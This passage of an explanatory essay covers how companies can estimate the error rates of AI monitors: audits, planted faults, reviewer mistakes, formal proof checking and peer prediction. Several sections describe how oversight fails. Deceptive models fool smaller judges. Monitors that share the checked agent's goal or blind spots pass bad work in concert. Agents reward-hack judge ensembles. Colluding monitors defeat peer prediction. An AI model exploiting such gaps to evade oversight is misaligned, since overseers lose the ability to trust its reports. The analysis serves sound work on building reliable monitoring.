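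The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical problems, many of which occurred when the laptop went to sleep or was low on battery. If those runs count as failures, the method succeeded in 90% of runs.

Without the final state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average, in runs of 316 to 353 actions. The same outages had removed actions from both logs, so the logs overlapped too much, as the catches of two monitors do when they share misses. The final state helped because its gaps had a different cause. For a company with two AI monitors that read code, an automated test that runs the code might help in a similar way.

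Theodoro also simulated ways in which the method can fail:

- When the logs lost 10% more of the actions that the final state couldn't show, the interval contained the true number 65% of the time. At 20% more, this fell to 19%.
- When the logs lost actions in blocks of 12, it was 56%.
- When the agent could run many actions through a tool that no log itemised, it was 76%.

The output gave no sign of a problem in any of these cases. The intervals were barely wider with 20% more loss than with none. Theodoro concludes that people have to check the method's conditions by examining how the logs work, because the estimate can't show that a condition has failed. Theodoro also cites Parit Kansal's earlier attempt to count labelling errors with AI judges and capture-recapture. Its intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

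### Auditing what every monitor passed

The only direct way to find what every monitor missed is to check some of the items they all passed, as Gun did with the annual reports.

These audits usually find few bad items, and often none. If a share p of the passed items is bad, the probability of finding none in n random checks is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a company that finds no bad items can be 95% confident that the share is below 3/n. After 300 clean checks, that upper limit is 1%.

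Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many items the monitors passed. The next table shows an example in which the monitors passed 99,000 items and people confirmed that 500 of the flagged items were bad.

| Passed items checked, none bad | Highest share of bad items | Bad items missed, at most | Panel's sensitivity, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2,970 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% | 990 | 34% |
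| 1,000 | 0.3% | 297 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 99 | 83% |

Here, the panel's sensitivity is the share of bad items that at least one monitor flags. After 300 clean checks, it could still be only one third. Showing that it is at least 90% would take about 5,300 clean checks.

These limits hold only if the items are chosen at random. If an engineer picks the 300 items any other way, the checks prove only that those 300 are good, and any number of the other 98,700 could be bad. The company can still check suspicious items more often, using a warning score such as SCUR, as long as it samples randomly within each level of suspicion and weights the results accordingly.

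Choi and colleagues tested this approach with GPT-5.5's stated confidence, which doesn't have to be accurate for the method to work. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when each confidence group received labels in proportion to its size. Simple random sampling would give about 2.8. Giving every group the same number of labels raised the error to 4.6, because most answers were in a few large groups.

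### Planted faults

A company can also create items that it knows to be bad by planting faults in good ones. Suppose it plants 50 faults and the monitors find 40 of them, along with 60 real faults that engineers confirm. If the monitors find real faults as easily as planted ones, they have found 80% of the real faults, so there are 75 in total. If they find only 40% of the real faults, there are 150 in total, and the company couldn't tell from these counts which is true.

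It is easy to plant faults that are too obvious. Monitors can spot a weak model's mistakes much more easily than a strong model's, as in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues. Testing a monitor on faults that a weak model wrote could therefore greatly exaggerate how well it checks a strong model.

Real faults from the past are more convincing. Takamatsu and colleagues describe two experiments in which the software engineer Lionel Briand and colleagues had professionals inspect four requirements documents. The researchers had put back 15 to 29 defects in each document that its writers had originally made or that later stages of development had exposed. A software company could do the same by undoing old bug fixes. However, these would all be bugs that someone had found, and a monitor might recognise them if its training data included the fixes.

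Comparing two monitors, A and B, gives a partial check on whether planted faults are realistic. If B flags 80% of the planted faults that A flags but only 60% of the confirmed real faults that A flags, the planted faults are probably too easy. Even if the percentages match, planted and real faults may still differ among those that neither monitor can find.

### When the reviewers make mistakes

The methods so far treat the human reviewer's verdict as the truth. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy Using a "Fuzzy Gold Standard"* used simulations to study how errors in the reference standard affect a test's estimated accuracy. The test looks less accurate than it is if its errors are independent of the standard's, but it can look more accurate than it is if the two share errors.

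For example, take a base rate of 20% and a reviewer who misses 10% of bad items and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. The table shows how a monitor would score against this reviewer. In the last column, the monitor makes every mistake the reviewer makes, as well as others.

| | True value | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 91% |
| Monitor's specificity | 90% | 88% | 95% |

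If the mistakes are independent and the company knows the reviewer's error rates, it can apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to the reviewer's answers. The reviewer calls 22% of all items bad, so the corrected base rate is (0.22 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 20%. Of the items the monitor flags, the reviewer calls 61.7% bad, which corrects to 66.7%. The monitor flags 24% of all items, so the bad items it catches make up 16% of the total. Dividing this by the base rate gives the monitor's correct sensitivity, 80%. Choi and colleagues also extend their method to reviewers who make mistakes.

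The company could estimate the reviewer's error rates by having a more careful group re-examine some of the items. Correcting for those errors doesn't work, however, if the reviewer and the monitor share mistakes and the company doesn't know how many. Reviewers should therefore give their own verdict before seeing the monitor's, which they might otherwise simply accept.

Reviewers' mistakes matter most in audits of passed items. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 1% of good items will report about three misses in 300 checks even if there are none. If a reviewer recognises only half of the bad items, the limit after a clean audit of 300 items is 2% instead of 1%. If the company doesn't know what share of the bad items the reviewer would recognise, it can't calculate a limit.

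## What follows for outputs that people cannot check?

A company can build a verified sample only if someone can verify the items. AI agents now also produce work that very few people, if any, can check. Estimates of a monitor's error rates on that work depend on assumptions that nobody can test on the work itself.

### When the answer key has more mistakes than the model

Human verdicts can serve as a gold standard only while people make far fewer mistakes than the system they are checking. For some calculations in theoretical physics, this may no longer be true. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, a typical one of which would take a world expert about a day or less. With web search and other tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of them. Its score was initially lower because several more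 of its answers differed from the specialists' solutions. When the specialists rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own work, and every corrected solution agreed with the model's answer.

Human review was still useful, because the specialists could settle these disputes once they knew where to look. But anyone who treated their first answers as ground truth would have underrated the model.

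Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They asked physicists to re-examine 250 questions from four physics benchmarks, on which GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts were all marked wrong. The question or the reference solution was faulty in 143 cases, the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer in 95, and the model was wrong in only 12. The physicists also examined all 50 questions in a fifth benchmark, CMT-Benchmark, and found defects in 30.

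Apart from CMT-Benchmark and one other, these checks concentrated on answers that differed from the key. An answer that matches a wrong key is never rechecked this way. Medical researchers call this procedure discrepancy analysis, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that it is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates.

Suppose a monitor is wrong on 100 of 1,000 items and a reviewer is wrong on 60, including 40 that the monitor also gets wrong. The two disagree on 80 items, so the monitor's apparent error rate is 8%. If a perfect referee then settles the 80 disagreements, the monitor turns out to be wrong on 60 of them, and its apparent error rate falls to 6%. The true rate is 10%, so the extra checking has made the estimate worse.

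This bias is probably small in TheoPhysEval, because two solvers who make mistakes will rarely reach the same hard-to-guess number. But some of the specialists had used AI tools on their own problems, which makes the answer key and the models more likely to share mistakes.

The method used to settle disagreements may also be biased toward one side. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* describes studies of a PCR test for gut infections, which detects DNA. When the test disagreed with older methods, researchers settled the disagreements with other PCR-based tests, which would be expected to agree with the new test. A company takes the same risk when it uses another AI model to settle disagreements between its reviewers and its monitors.

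When reviewers are less accurate than monitors, scoring monitors against them can rank a worse monitor above a better one. If a reviewer is wrong on 10% of items, a monitor that makes exactly the same mistakes gets a perfect score and beats a monitor that is wrong on only 2%.

### Do monitors still beat chance?

The label-free formulas can rule out the mirror-image solution only if the monitors beat chance, and on hard tasks they may not. Zhou and colleagues found that some monitors did worse than guessing on hard reasoning problems written in ordinary language. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the monitors' sensitivity and specificity levelled off at about 65%, even for the most capable ones.

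Deliberate deception makes these outputs harder to judge. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, told some models to give convincing wrong answers and asked smaller models to judge the answers. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge did worse than chance.

How well a monitor works depends largely on whether checking an answer is easier than producing it. A model that can't solve a Sudoku may still be able to check a finished one, but it can't check a date it doesn't know. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a group of tasks where verifying an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. On these tasks, we should expect monitors to fail at about the same point as the agents they check.

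A monitor can also beat chance and still be of little use. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians passed 67.7% of a set of AI-written university-level proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. The model therefore rejected 9.8% of the proofs, and the mathematicians rejected 32.3%. Even if every proof the model rejected was bad, it caught only about 30% of the bad ones.

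### Do error rates carry over from checkable work?

If monitors' error rates stay the same, researchers can measure them on work that people can check and use the Rogan-Gladen correction to apply them to the rest. But in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, monitors missed far more of a strong model's mistakes than of a weak model's.

Suppose a company measures a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 95% on checkable answers. It then runs the monitor on 1,000 answers that nobody can check, of which 200 are bad, and the sensitivity there is really 17%, the same drop as in one of those experiments. The monitor flags 34 bad answers and 40 good ones. The correction turns this flag rate of 7.4% into a base rate of 3.8%:

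| | Company's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 38 | 200 |
| Bad answers that the monitor missed | 12 | 166 |

The low flag rate looks like good news, although the real reason for it is that the monitor has stopped noticing the mistakes.

Training a verifier has a similar limit. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) used a trained verifier to help choose among a model's candidate solutions. On hard problems, a plain majority vote was right 42.9% of the time. A verifier trained only on easy and medium problems raised this to 46.2%, and one also trained on hard problems raised it to 53.4%. The better verifier needed labels for hard problems, which a company lacks when nobody can check the work.

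The company could be misled if it measured the error rates at several levels of difficulty and extended the trend, because Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the trend may change shape. On problems of medium difficulty, monitors that were better at solving problems themselves also judged more accurately, and the relationship was close to a straight line. On hard problems the relationship was nearly flat, so extending the line from the medium problems would have predicted an improvement that did not happen.

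A company could simulate this problem by pretending that only junior engineers are available. It would estimate the monitors' error rates from the changes that junior engineers can judge, then have senior engineers check those estimates on harder changes. Success would be encouraging, but it would not show that estimates from the hardest changes senior engineers understand also hold for changes that nobody understands.

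### Are failures common enough to count?

Failures become harder to count as agents improve. GPT-6 Astra's single failure on 50 problems is compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.05% to 11%. At a rate of 2%, the researchers would need about 2,500 problems to observe 50 failures. Solving each problem by hand can take a world expert up to a day, so solving them all could take several years.

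When a model makes fewer mistakes than the answer key used to grade it, most disagreements between them come from errors in the key. If the key is wrong on 5% of problems and the model on 2%, that share is about seven in ten.

Yet the most ambitious work may produce plenty of failures to count, and the difficulty is recognising them. Ansari and colleagues also gave agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them.

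### Monitors with a common reason to be wrong

More accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, so using stronger monitors doesn't make it more plausible that their errors are independent. Monitors can also err in the same direction. Gonzalez and colleagues found that four of their seven judges gave proofs higher scores than the mathematicians did, by up to 0.18 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging those judges' scores would not remove the leniency.

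Most of the shared errors measured so far look like accidental results of training, task difficulty or prompting. But monitors could also have a common reason to give the same wrong verdict. Training may have taught all of them to favour a certain kind of output, or they may be copies of the agent they check and share whatever goal led it to produce the faulty work. In either case, they would reach the same verdict without needing to communicate.

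Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 items are bad. Three monitors each catch 80% of 900 of the bad items, but flag the other 100 only 10% of the time, the same rate at which they wrongly flag good items. If their errors are otherwise independent, the three-monitor formulas fit the verdicts perfectly but give a base rate of 9% and a sensitivity of 80%. The true figures are 10% and 73%.

Errors of this size would be harmless if the 100 items were typical. But if monitors have a reason to pass certain items, those items may matter most, and sensitivity on them is 10%. The consistency floor would not help if the monitors gave consistent answers about these items. Planted faults would help only if the monitors had the same reason to pass them.

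### How selection concentrates shared errors

Companies also use monitors to choose outputs. They might release only work that every monitor passes, or have an agent write many versions and keep the one with the highest score. Both practices remove the mistakes that monitors catch, so the mistakes left in the chosen outputs are the ones that all the monitors miss.

In the next example, 2,000 of 10,000 items are bad, and all three monitors pass 100 of these because of a shared blind spot. Each monitor catches 80% of the other bad items and passes 90% of the good ones, and the monitors' errors on these items are independent. The company keeps only the items that all three pass.

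| | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Good items | 8,000 | 5,832 |
| Other bad items | 1,900 | 15 |
| Bad items in the blind spot | 100 | 100 |

Selection here cuts the share of bad items from 20% to 1.9%, but items in the monitors' blind spot rise from 5% of the bad items to 87%. A second round with the same monitors would therefore remove almost only good items.

Searching for high scores applies more pressure. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study what happens when an agent writes K candidate answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest average score from several judges. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the judges' mistakes instead of doing better work. In their model, each judge's score is a sum of three parts:

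score = quality of the answer + judge's leniency on this prompt + error on this answer

The leniency is the same for every candidate, so it can't change which one wins. The errors can. Averaging cancels the part of the error that differs between judges but leaves the part they share. If v is the variance of the average error, and the errors follow a bell curve or have tails no heavier than one, the winning answer's expected overstatement, apart from leniency, is at most

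√(2v × ln K)

The table gives this limit for nine judges, in units of one judge's typical error. The last column uses the correlation of 0.391 from Kohli's panel only as an illustration, because Kohli measured right and wrong verdicts rather than scores.

| Candidates | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

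The limit grows slowly with the number of candidates, but the correlation doubles it in every row. The limit is a worst case, and in Afrin and Shihab's simulations the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of it.

They also tried the procedure on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a very small model that wrote 32 candidate answers per problem. At least one candidate was correct on about 37% of the test problems. The best single judge picked a correct answer on 7.5% of the problems, and choosing by the average score of five judges did so on 10%. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores, including CARE, was clearly better than the plain average.

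### Why judges' scores can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can measure the error that all judges share. They start with any explanation of the scores, add some amount to an answer's quality and subtract the same amount from every judge's error, which leaves the scores unchanged. The only restriction is that the added amounts must average zero across the possible answers.

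Suppose three judges score two answers, and their leniencies are −1, 0 and +1.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the three judges | 7, 8, 9 | 4, 5, 6 |
| First explanation: quality | 8 | 5 |
| First explanation: shared error | 0 | 0 |
| Second explanation: quality | 5 | 8 |
| Second explanation: shared error | +3 | −3 |

Both explanations reproduce all six scores, but under the second, the worse answer wins. The judges disagree by the same amount either way, so their disagreement can't be used to detect when the worse answer has won.

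The proof leaves two options, making further assumptions about the errors or bringing in outside information about quality. Afrin and Shihab call a source of such information an anchor. A single imperfect anchor is not enough, because its mistakes look like errors that all the judges share. If the anchor rates an answer two points too low, every judge seems to have overrated it by two points.

Two anchors solve this if their mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. The company measures the judges' errors against each anchor separately, then calculates the covariance between the two sets of measurements. The anchors' own mistakes cancel out in the covariance. This method also assumes independence, but the company can choose two very different anchors, such as an exact check and an AI model.

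The practical results were weak. When Afrin and Shihab compared two AI anchors from different model families, the ratings correlated at 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which have no answer key. Their method also guarantees a limit on the overstatement, but with 80 pairs of answers the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

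### Proofs that a computer can check

A program can check some outputs without a human or AI judge. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge therefore released only about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic.

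The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the result the next day. They announced "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Their checks correspond to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release:

- Does the formal statement in the code mean the same as the informal one?
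- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks the logic?

Only the first question requires a judgment about meaning, and people can make that judgment for the Riemann hypothesis because its statement is short, even though the proof is enormous. The mathematicians didn't have to understand the argument or trust the model that found it. A human author's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, written in ordinary prose, appeared the same day, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it.

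Formal proofs could also supply verified samples of work that people can't check themselves. A company could ask its monitors to judge ordinary written versions of difficult proofs, then compare their verdicts with the results of checking the formal versions in Lean. This would directly test whether error rates measured on work that people understand carry over to work that they don't. Proofs known to be wrong would be harder to collect, because failing to formalise a proof doesn't show that it is wrong. The results might not apply outside mathematics, for example to research plans or business advice.

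### Running the code and waiting for results

Running code against tests is a weaker check than a proof, because tests cover only the behaviour someone thought to test. The tests can also be wrong. *Veritas* (2026) describes a way to examine them using solutions whose correctness is known in advance. The reference solution must pass, while a solution that does nothing and a near-miss that omits one step must both fail. Deleting any single check from the test should let some wrong solution through; otherwise, there is no evidence that the check does anything. This method exposed defects in the official tests of existing benchmarks.

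Other outputs become easier to check with time, such as a weather forecast once the day it covers has passed. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) has a category for tasks like this, which become checkable once missing information is available. In another category, the correct answer depends on who is evaluating it, so no fixed checker can be right every time.

Later outcomes have drawbacks as a source of truth. The company must wait for them, and by then it may be using different monitors. A good plan can also fail through bad luck. If the concern is a rare disaster, the outcome comes too late to be useful.

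### Scoring monitors by how well they predict one another

Peer prediction is a method from economics for getting honest reports when nobody can check them. It rewards participants when their reports help predict what others will report. Qiu and colleagues adapted it to language models' answers to questions, and a company could apply it to monitors' verdicts in the same way.

A separate model, the expert, first estimates how likely participant B is to give the answer it gave. It then sees participant A's answer and estimates again. A's score is

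ln(probability after seeing A's answer) − ln(probability before)

If A's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, A scores 0.92. If it lowers the estimate to 10%, A scores −0.69. Every participant takes each role in turn, and the scores are averaged. The expert only needs to know how one answer bears on another, not which answer is right.

Qiu and colleagues restate a known theorem that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can gain by being the only one to depart from it. No other equilibrium gives participants a higher reward. The theorem assumes that the participants and experts all have the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second theorem drops that assumption but requires large numbers of participants and experts.

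Peer prediction did well in several experiments. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive, which lowered its accuracy. Further training with peer prediction scores restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Peer prediction also distinguished honest from deceptive answers when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size.

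The choice of expert mattered a lot, however. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, the scores had a correlation of 0.19 with whether answers were correct. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the correlation was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. A model of the same size used as an ordinary judge reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, which again assumes that the results carry over to questions without known answers.

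The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across topics in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

The theorem does not rule out equilibria in which the reports carry no information about quality. If every monitor passes everything, the expert can predict each verdict perfectly and every monitor scores zero. A monitor that switches to honest reporting still scores zero, so it gains nothing by switching. If all the monitors swap "good" and "bad", they score the same as honest ones, which is the mirror-image problem again.

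Monitors could score higher by reporting something other than quality. Suppose half of the items are bad and each monitor judges items correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Honest monitors score 0.07 on average. If half of the items are polished, independently of quality, and every monitor can see this without error, monitors score 0.69 by reporting polish instead. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that a participant's only information is its own honest answer.

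Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that collusion is a further gap. In one test with four participants, honesty scored higher than deception when one participant was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. Results were better with a much smaller expert, though mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Like several of the label-free methods, peer prediction ranks participants without estimating how often any of them is wrong.

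A little ground truth may help more than a better scoring rule. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied settings such as students grading one another's work, where a teaching assistant can mark a few assignments. They compared many peer-prediction schemes with a simple rule that occasionally rewards a grader for agreeing with the teaching assistant and otherwise gives a fixed reward. The simple rule gave stronger incentives for honesty and needed fewer of the teaching assistant's marks. However, it requires someone who can mark the work, and there may be no such person for outputs beyond human ability.
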